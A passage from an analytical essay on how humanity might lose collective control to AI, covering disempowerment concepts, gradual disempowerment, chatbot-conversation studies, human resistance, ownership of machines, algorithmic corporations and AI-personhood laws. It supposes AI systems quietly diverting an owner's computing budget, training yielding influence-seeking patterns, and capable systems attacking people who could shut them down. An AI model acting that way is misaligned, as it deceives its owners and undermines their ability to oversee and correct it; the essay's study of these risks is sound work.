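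Nyholm's distinction also separates humanity's control over machines from its control over its own future, which is closer to self-control. Britain gave up control of India in 1947 and went on governing itself. Humanity could likewise stop controlling some of its machines without losing collective control, as long as those machines did not then decide humanity's future.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three possible losses. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Power over others can be legitimate, as in Bales's example of a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social connections. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over the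 decisions that shape civilisation.

None of these follows automatically from machines becoming more powerful. Bales distinguishes the ability to do more from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains the first kind of power, and so do the patients. Only the second kind has to come at someone's expense, so it is a mistake to infer human disempowerment directly from more capable AI. He also suggests that machines would have a reason to dominate people only within a certain range of ability. Weaker machines could not do it, and stronger ones would neither need human labour nor fear human resistance. Very strong machines might therefore disenfranchise people without dominating them, by deciding everything important about the future while leaving people alone in their daily lives.

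A willing handover could have the same result. Suppose humanity voted, after a long debate, to let machines make every major decision forever, and the machines looked after everyone well. Nobody would be incapacitated. It is harder to say whether anyone would be dominated, because the voters consented, as the team does to its coach. But on a view Bales takes from Philip Pettit, a ruler who is able to control people illegitimately dominates them even without doing so. Humanity would be completely disenfranchised. Of the three ideas, disenfranchisement is the closest to a loss of collective control, but it is narrower, because Bales would not count humanity as disenfranchised if a single human dictator made all the decisions.

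Bales leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad, and says that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. A definition of the singularity should also leave this open, requiring only that humanity no longer decides its future, whether the machines decide well or badly.

People are more likely to agree to many small handovers than to hold a single vote on giving up control, and they might never agree to the combined effect. Even a unanimous vote would express only the voters' consent. Unlike a basketball team, which can look for another coach, the voters' grandchildren could not reverse the decision they inherited.

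## Could control pass to machines gradually, without a takeover?

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even if no machine seizes power and every machine does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed case that this could happen, and begin by asking why institutions serve people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer institutions in two ways. They do it openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying, because employers depend on workers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people who believe and repeat them. An institution that ruined the people it relied on would eventually ruin itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.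 If AI made people unnecessary, both kinds of influence would weaken, and institutions could gradually stop doing what people want.

### How the losses would add up

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Most demand therefore comes from people who earn their money by working. If machines did most of the work, people would have much less money, and so less influence over what firms produce. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines necessary sooner. People might get little warning from wages, because in one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is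 complete.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they direct 95 per cent of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 5 per cent. If the human part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part by 30 per cent, after twenty years people spend 81 per cent more than before but direct only 15 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

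Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear with their communities. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that machines could sustain a culture nobody wanted.

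States have needed their citizens' taxes, work and military service, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil and answer less to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it found oil. But Norway also needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and a fully automated state would not need people for this work.

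A healthy institution might correct a failing one, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can also corrupt each other, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state later treats them badly, they have fewer ways to make it stop.

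Retired people complicate the argument that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. Democracies treat them fairly well, and politicians are afraid of losing their votes. People can evidently keep their influence without doing much paid work if others uphold their rights. But the officials and workers who uphold retired people's rights are human, and they have a personal stake in those rights because they have parents and expect to grow old. The example therefore doesn't show that everyone could stop working and keep the same influence.

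Better control over individual machines would not prevent a gradual loss of human control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concentrates on self-improving superintelligence because he thinks anyone who could control the hardest case could also handle the simpler ones. This reasoning doesn't extend to gradual disempowerment, because a firm with perfectly obedient machines would have just as much reason to replace its workers, and probably more.

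### Earlier versions of the argument

Butler imagined a similar drift in 1863, but the best-known modern version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. In his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he suggested that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, even though they had never deliberately handed over power or had it taken from them. As society grew more complex, people would let machines decide more because the results were better. Eventually nobody would understand the decisions that kept the system running, and switching it off would amount to suicide.

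Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by Kurzweil and quoted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. The passage explains why people could not reverse the process at the end, but it is less convincing about why they would not stop halfway, when they could still see where it was leading.

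The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave one possible reason in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but these are often poor substitutes for what people care about. For example, a police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes. If the system discouraged victims from reporting, the figures would improve while the streets became more dangerous, and the city would see no reason to stop using it. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Christiano also warns that training can produce patterns that try to expand their own influence, and that these could cause sudden rather than gradual breakdowns.

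In a 2021 post on what he called multipolar failure, another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, described how control could pass to machines through trade. Firms would automate their management to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated firms because those are faster too. A mining firm might sell ore to a steel firm, which sells steel to a robot maker, which sells robots back to the mine. Once such a "production web" supplies all its own needs, it has no commercial reason to look after human workers or customers. It could use up the farmland and drinking water that people need, even if no firm intended to harm them.

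Critch's firms would still operate under laws, so his story needs an explanation of why governments would let them continue. Kulveit and colleagues try to provide one by adding the state and culture to the argument. They also report that in 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. That estimate is a personal judgement and can't be calculated from the production web alone.

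### Evidence from conversations with a chatbot

People might also give up influence in private, by letting a chatbot tell them what to believe or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

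One study of chatbot transcripts defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, users who repeatedly ask a chatbot what to say to a partner, and send its answers word for word, are letting it make personal choices for them, even if the messages suit them.

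One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
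| The user is severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| The user seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| The user seems to have acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

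Because one week of data cannot show a trend, Sharma and colleagues also used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. A change in who gave ratings might explain it, because as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining ratings.

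Users also approved of conversations with this potential more often than average. Training a chatbot only to please users in the short term might therefore make the problem worse.

The study reveals much less about society than about individuals. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations and carried little risk by these measures, yet AI might replace people in this kind of work. A programmer who loses her job to a machine may still have accurate beliefs and sound values but much less economic power. Sharma and colleagues accept that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Their definition also excludes the loss of most skills, so sailors who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars do not count as disempowered. That is reasonable for one sailor, but a society in which nobody could run the waterworks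 by hand would have lost a way of taking back control.

Conversations could still affect society if they pushed many people in the same direction. Suppose one side leads a referendum by 52 per cent to 48. If chatbots change 3 per cent of the votes equally in both directions, the result stays the same. If they move 3 per cent of all voters from the leading side to the other, the trailing side wins by 51 to 49, even though each conversation may have looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so we can't tell from their figures whether the distortions had a common direction.

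### Would people let it happen?

In all these accounts, people lose influence with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this implausible. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues together with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. In his view, both accounts include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would check it, as when layoffs cause strikes that lead to limits on automation.

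Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. Customers who think their bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused. A backlash could therefore grow much faster than AI's real effect on jobs.

Such beliefs can lead to organised conflict. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than nineteenth-century textile workers were. Personal relationships with AI could also produce both camps, since some people would grow attached to a machine that guided them and others would resent it.

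He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and political traditions, so AI would spread through them at different speeds and meet different kinds of resistance. Early decisions can be hard to reverse. Britain chose between rival railway gauges by law in 1846, and decisions made now about who may own or modify AI models could last as long.

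His historical examples show that people resist, but not that resistance succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government defeated them by sending thousands of soldiers and making machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830 did better, since in many places the machines were slow to return. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers.

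Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive AI autonomy, so the claim that they include only reinforcing feedback is slightly too strong. They also argue that firms would have strong reasons to get around such measures. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict. They expect automated surveillance and policing to prevent serious unrest, but this could work only once a state had automated both. Until then, it would have to send human officers against people who were losing their jobs, and the officers might fear for their own jobs too.

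Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He does not say under what conditions resistance would win, and he presents his work as a way to widen the range of possible futures considered, not as a forecast.

### The "social singularity"

Jedlička uses "technological singularity" for a threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion. A "social singularity" is a break in society that occurs when people act as if that threshold were near or certain, strongly enough to redirect how AI develops or who governs it. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify. The break could come years before any intelligence explosion and even prevent it, making the prediction self-defeating. A revolt could also fail, and its suppression might strengthen the existing order for decades.

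If the singularity is defined by loss of collective control, a social singularity could be its opposite, because voters and governments that stopped a dangerous project after foreseeing the result would be exercising collective control. But fear might lead to riots or a war that destroyed the data centres. AI would then stop without any institution having decided that it should, and people would have lost control of events, though not to machines.

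The idea of a social singularity also needs a clearer threshold. Expecting a breakthrough can speed up AI development or slow it down, and Jedlička allows for both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, and that several powerful corporations were financing projects to build superintelligence. If money spent in expectation of superintelligence counts, the social singularity may already have begun.

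### Competition and short-sighted politics

Defenders of the gradual scenario can reply that competition would defeat most resistance. If workers in one country won limits on automation, business might move to countries without such limits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could become those whose people have the least influence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race between governments, because no state can rely on others for its security.

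However, Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivalry to restrain AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to give the rival dominance, and that fear of sabotage would deter such projects. Competition would then provide some of the feedback that Jedlička finds missing. But the threat of sabotage is better at deterring sudden leaps than gradual disempowerment. A government might attack a data centre that was training a superintelligence, but it would be very unlikely to attack because another country had automated its insurance companies.

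Resistance might also fail because politicians think only about the near future. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Each emergency takes money and experts away from prevention, until nobody in government is able to challenge what AI systems recommend. The values of an earlier time then stay fixed in those systems after people's own values have changed. Sahoo models the human capacity to challenge AI, C, with an equation that amounts to

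C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, δ is the loss that delegation causes, and α is a further loss that applies only when people leave their capacity unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If people delegated everything, they would lose 17 per cent of their remaining capacity each year and more than half of it within four years. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after about 18 years, or about 25 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

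This model can't refute Jedlička, because it assumes the point he disputes. The equation includes no way for people to train new experts or elect a government that would hire them, so capacity (C) can only fall or stay the same. Sahoo admits that such a smooth model cannot represent revolutions or sudden changes of regime.

The paper's historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, and that the 2007 figure was about 86 per cent of all federal spending. The government spent roughly 2.7 trillion dollars that year, so the real share was closer to 5 per cent.

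Slow politics could still make a large difference. Suppose resistance is strongest when machines have taken over a lot of work but the remaining workers can still stop production by striking. Its strength might then be the machines' share of output multiplied by the human share. In the earlier example, where machines gain 4 percentage points of output a year, resistance peaks when each share is half, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

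If people need ten years to turn a grievance into an organised movement, resistance peaks when machines produce 70 per cent of output. The movement then reflects the grievances of ten years earlier, when the machines' share was 30 per cent, and workers can stop only the 30 per cent of output that people still produce. The movement's strength is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, little more than a third of its peak without the delay.

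The calculation leaves out voting and sabotage, which don't depend on having a job, so it probably understates what determined people could do. But it suggests that Jedlička could be right about one period and Kulveit and colleagues about another. Resistance could grow for years while people's work still mattered, then fade as that work stopped mattering.

The result would also depend on what people demanded. Even short-sighted politicians would notice mass unemployment, and the quickest way to calm protests would be to pay people who had lost their jobs. Jedlička mentions redistribution and protected roles together as ways to avoid conflict, but they would affect control differently. If the law required human judges and police officers, some people could still refuse an order. Payments would prevent poverty but give recipients no such power, unless perhaps they came with part-ownership of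 the machines.

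## Does owning the machines keep people in control of them?

Part-ownership of the machines would give people an income that didn't depend on their work. Ownership normally brings power too, because the owner of a machine has the right to decide what it does, sell it or switch it off. If people owned every AI system as they own tractors, it might seem that humanity could lose control of them only by giving them away.

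The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argues for worker ownership in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He asks readers to imagine robots that could do their jobs and earn what they now earn. People who owned their robot replacements would keep their income and gain free time. If others owned the robots, the same people would be looking for new work at lower pay. Labour's share of national income fell in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009. In response, Freeman wants workers to acquire capital, preferably shares in the firms that employ them.

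His title claims more than this thought experiment supports. The experiment is about who receives the income, but to rule the world the owners would also have to decide what the robots do.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why ownership could matter more after human-level AI. Capital is everything productive except labour. At present, hammers are little use without hands, so each extra hammer adds less than the last and makes hands more valuable. In developed countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Once machines can do all the work, adding machines no longer requires more workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100 per cent. They conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when this change comes, or to their heirs.

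Owners might also find it easier to turn money into results. Today a rich investor has to find gifted people and put up with their ideas about what is worth doing, and any of them can resign. With enough computers, an owner could copy a capable machine a thousand times.

In this forecast, some people own far more than others, but the machines remain property throughout. The forecast assumes that whoever owns the machines also controls them.

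### Title, income and effective control

Ownership usually combines title (the legal right to something), the income it produces, and effective control over it, but these can be separated. In a family trust, for example, the trustees hold title to a house and the grandchildren receive the rent, while the terms of the trust may prevent any of them from selling it.

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the best-known separation of ownership from control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44 per cent of them, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Shares in these companies were so widely scattered that no shareholder could outvote the managers. Shareholders still had a claim on the profits, but managers decided what the company did and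 largely chose the board.

Shareholders can sometimes take control back from managers. In 2021 an investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board against the management's wishes. This was possible because investors understood the oil business well enough to judge the managers, and because other people could do the managers' jobs.

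Control doesn't require ownership either. In March 2019, after two crashes, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. They did not own the aircraft, but the airlines that did had to stop flying them. Humanity could control its machines in the same way, through rules that bind every owner.

| Case | Title | Income | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer drives her own tractor | Farmer | Farmer | Farmer |
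| A saver invests in a fund that holds shares in a large company | The fund holds the shares | Saver | Mostly the company's managers |
| A state taxes machine-run firms and pays every citizen | The firms' owners | Owners and citizens | Whoever runs the firms, within the law |
| A firm's owner cannot follow the decisions its machines make | Owner | Owner, as far as she can tell | Mostly the machines |

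Suppose a woman owns a shipping line run by AI systems. It earns 100 million pounds a year before computing costs, and the systems spend 40 million of that on computing. If 25 million would have been enough, they are using 15 million a year for purposes she did not choose. Even accurate accounts would not reveal this, because they would not show how well the firm could run on less computing.

She still has an owner's usual powers. She can order the systems to spend less, but if they predict that profits will collapse, she can't tell whether the prediction is right. She can sell the firm, but the buyer will have the same problem. She can also switch the systems off, but if the line is worth 600 million pounds as a working business and 100 million as idle ships, doing so would cost her 500 million, and she is unlikely to do it over a suspected waste of 15 million a year.

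An owner can keep control of something she doesn't understand. Most shareholders in a drug company could not follow its chemistry, so they rely on auditors, regulators and comparisons with rival firms. The shipping owner could likewise use a different developer's AI system to check the first, or compare her costs with those of other lines. These checks work only if they are independent. If every shipping line uses the same model, they may all overspend by the same amount, and she won't be able to detect it by comparing costs.

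An owner's legal title to her machines also depends on courts that recognise it and officers who enforce it. If machines did that work too, she could enforce her right to switch off her own systems only if other machines carried out the court's order.

### The fall of the landowners

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital would not keep people in control, even if they started with all of it and the change was peaceful and lawful. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. They still became at best a minor force within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

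Millidge thinks landowners' position weakened partly because factories, which earned far more, replaced land as the main form of capital. AI may bring an equally sharp change, and the people who own most of today's capital could end up owning the wrong kind.

Buying a small part of everything may not protect an investor from this, because, Millidge argues, most growth in such periods comes from new firms, which outsiders can rarely buy into. Many industrialists began with a small loan and then reinvested their profits, so they did not need other people's capital. Consistent with this worry, Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

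His next reason is value "leakage". To keep all the value, owners would have to charge each user the most that user would pay. Suppose three machine-run firms would pay up to 100, 70 and 40 pounds for the same amount of computing power, and one human owner controls the supply. If the owner has to set a single price, the best is 70 pounds, which brings in 140 pounds from two sales. The first firm would have paid 100, so it keeps 30. To get that 30 as well, the owner would have to know what each firm could earn with the computing power. Outsiders rarely know this in a new industry. Landlords, by contrast, could take almost all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield.

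Growth then multiplies whatever the owners have lost, which produces the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Millidge notes that a minor rich family with a country house probably lives better now than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

His last reason is that managers know more about their firm than investors do, and care more about it. AI managers would also be faster and cleverer than their owners and better at coordinating with one another. He therefore thinks the practical point of no return could pass while people still owned most of the economy. This reason extends Berle and Means's argument to machine managers, and is the only one of his reasons that doesn't require machines to own anything.

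The comparison with the aristocracy has weaknesses. British landowners often profited from the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry his coal, and the Grosvenor family turned fields into Mayfair and Belgravia. They also declined slowly. Britain still had a marquess as prime minister in 1902, well over a century after James Watt's first commercial steam engines. Politics and trade caused much of the decline. Imported grain lowered farm rents from the 1870s, death duties reduced large estates, and reforms gave the vote to many more men.

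A more serious difficulty is that the landowners lost their position to other people. Industrialists and workers had a legal right to keep what they earned, while the steam engines owned nothing. The history is good evidence that owners of old capital can lose their position to owners of new capital, but not that owners can lose it to their own property. If people own the firm that keeps the extra 30 pounds in the computing example, the money has moved between people and humanity as a whole has not lost it.

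Millidge's essay and Trammell and Patel's both accept that new fortunes have regularly overtaken old ones, but they disagree about whether this will continue. Trammell and Patel expect it to stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up fortunes of their own. But he also says that firms have little direct reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful, and that independent ones are more likely to come from mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. His conclusion therefore depends much less on ordinary competition than the story of the landowners suggests.

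Owners could also lose their property to other people legally. In *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, an online discussion, one contributor imagines that some French nobles had made law and finance so complicated that the other nobles lost everything through due process instead of revolution. An owner who relied on machines to read her contracts might be similarly vulnerable.

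### Who receives the new wealth?

People's share of capital depends heavily on who owns new wealth. In an invented example, people own all capital at the start, but their holdings grow by 5 per cent a year while total capital grows by 30 per cent a year. They lose their majority in the fourth year. After ten years, they have 1.63 times their original capital, but total capital is 13.8 times as large, so their share is about 12 per cent.

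Fast growth alone does not produce this result. If people own all the new capital, their holdings also grow by 30 per cent a year and their share stays at 100 per cent. The first version makes the very strong assumption that they receive less than 5 per cent of the new capital. The table shows what happens if they receive more or less.

| Share of new capital that people receive | Human share of all capital after ten years |
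|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 5% | 12% |
| None | 7% |

If people own all capital at first, their share can fall only if something other than a person owns part of the new capital. Heavy spending by people could not explain the fall, because total capital would grow as slowly as theirs and they would still own all of it.

Millidge argues that keeping control of a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" if even 1 per cent of value leaks to newcomers. This may be right in the very long run, but how fast people's share shrinks depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns 30 per cent a year and its owners reinvest everything. Machines keep some of the return on human-owned capital and all of the return on their own. If they keep 1 per cent of the return on human-owned capital, people's share takes about 300 years to halve. If they keep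 10 per cent, it takes about 30 years, and if they keep 50 per cent, less than six. A modest tax on machine-held wealth could offset the smallest of these leaks, but not the largest.

Wealth can also leave human ownership without passing to a machine. A charitable foundation has no owners, and Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but one that earned 30 per cent would still grow quickly. If AI systems managed such a foundation under a dead founder's fixed instructions, perhaps nobody could redirect its wealth.

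### How could a machine hold property?

A machine that controls a company could use the company's legal rights without having any of its own. *Human Indignity* (2018) discusses a method that legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki had explored. A founder sets up a limited liability company, puts an algorithm in charge, and then leaves. The algorithm decides how the company uses its rights to own property, make contracts and perhaps spend money on political campaigns. No court or legislature would need to approve the arrangement in advance. But it might not last, because a model law that several American states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members.

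Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new legal form that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and the public record would show who owned it. The managing AI system would hold a secure digital key, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's certificate. The managing AI system could give other systems narrower permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars.

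AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so after an accident nobody may be able to work out which one was responsible. The proposal is meant to solve this problem by ensuring that investigators can always trace an A-corp to a human owner. It would also give courts assets to seize. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages, even if they did not care about the law. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that act in public to use A-corps.

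People would legally own an A-corp, but machines would run it day to day. An owner who disliked the results could withdraw the assets and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. If the systems received a tenth of each year's return and could accumulate it, the human owners in the example above would lose their majority within about 30 years.

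Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They answer that without A-corps the gains from automation would quite possibly go to a few AI companies, and that people could still vote to tax A-corps, license them or exclude them from critical sectors. The comparison with AI companies is fair, but the answer depends on governments keeping the power to tax. Trammell and Patel expect that power to weaken, because factories that need no local workers can move almost anywhere. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

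Another objection is that owners could use AI entities to limit their liability. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that these entities would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could divide a business among many of them with very little money in each. Suppose a company with assets of 10 million pounds operates 1,000 delivery drones, and one of them causes 5 million pounds of damage. The company can pay in full. If the owner had put each drone in its own company with 10,000 pounds, the victim might recover only 10,000. A-corps would have limited liability by default, although Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owners liable in some cases and are willing to change the rule if it works badly.

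Salib and Goldstein had already made a bolder proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which was to give AI systems themselves rights to property, contracts and compensation for harm. They reason that a capable system with its own goals has little to lose by attacking people who can switch it off or rewrite it at any time, and that people who know this have a reason to attack first. If both sides could make enforceable deals, each might gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

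This is a good argument as long as the machines need the trade. Trade gives less protection once they could take what they want more easily than they could buy it, and by then it might have made them rich. Even if peace lasted, the machines would own part of the new wealth, which is what would allow the human share to fall. The proposal may lower the risk of a sudden takeover while making a gradual loss of control more likely.

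Giving AI systems legal rights would not necessarily prevent people from shutting them down. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), courts already weigh one person's rights against another's, and the law could allow people to shut down a dangerous AI system after a fair procedure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly argues that while a carmaker can recall a defective model, a recall of AI systems with fundamental rights would have to respect those rights. If a public authority decided such cases, humanity might have more collective control than it does when each owner decides alone. But a hearing would have to finish before a dangerous system could do serious harm.

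In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject personhood for today's most advanced AI systems. They argue that these systems probably lack consciousness, and that even if they were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. They recommend, among other things, keeping natural persons in control and making machines' decisions readable. The shipping owner already has the right to give her machines orders but lacks the knowledge to use it well, so readable decisions would help her more than another legal right over them.

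### What the law allows now

AI systems generally cannot own property in their own names today, but companies that use them can. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed partly through software, which Arbel and colleagues treat as a precedent for A-corps. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving some robots the legal status of "electronic persons", but this did not become law.

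Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and that Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. It listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee among four states that have passed such a law. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's to plants and the weather.

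Bills in Missouri and Ohio would ban AI from owning property. Missouri's would also ban it from serving as a manager or director (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026), and Ohio's from any decision-making role in a company (Route Fifty, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The Ohio sponsor mainly worries that people will escape blame by shifting it to a machine. A Kentucky legislator gives a similar reason for a bill she wants to introduce in 2027 (LEX 18, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

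Laws of this kind could keep legal ownership with humans and prevent the dilution that Millidge predicts, where courts enforced them. They would do much less to address his point that managers have more power than owners. A company could satisfy a rule that directors must be human by appointing people who approve every recommendation from its AI systems without reading it. To enforce Ohio's broader ban, a court would have to distinguish directors who take advice from an AI system from those who only sign off on its decisions.

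## If a few people control the machines, has humanity lost control?

A law can keep machines' property in human hands without spreading it among many people. In case C, superhuman machines obey the few owners of one firm, and almost nobody else has a say in what the machines do. This is an extreme form of concentration of control, in which a few people, firms or states come to hold effective control over machines.

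### What each answer implies

If human control survives in case C, "human control" must mean that at least some people direct the machines. This definition concerns only the relationship between people and machines, and treats tyranny as a separate problem. But it implies that humanity is still in control when a single ruler directs the machines, so when humanity loses control could depend on chance. If the last owner died without an heir and the machines kept following his final instructions, humanity would lose control that day, even though nobody else's life had changed.

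If humanity has already lost control in case C, "collective control" must mean control through institutions that answer to their members, which is the more useful meaning. On this view, a singularity could happen without any machine disobeying an order and would be partly a political event. Anyone who accepts this view has to explain why earlier tyrannies were not singularities. The best answer is that they did not last and never covered the world. Tyrants needed other people's help, and they died. If the owners in case C had the same weaknesses, humanity might lose control for a time without passing a point of no return.

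It also matters what outsiders could still do about the owners.

| Version of case C | Do some people control the machines? | Does humanity control them through institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| A parliament can change the machines' instructions, and the owners comply | Yes | Yes |
| The owners defy parliament, but it can still cut off their electricity | Yes | Yes, while it is able and willing to do so |
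| The owners' machines run the power stations, courts and police | Yes | No |
| The owners have died, and the machines follow their last instructions | No | No |

The two answers differ only when the owners' machines run the state. Whether a firm or a government could come to own such machines depends on how control concentrates.

### How control could concentrate

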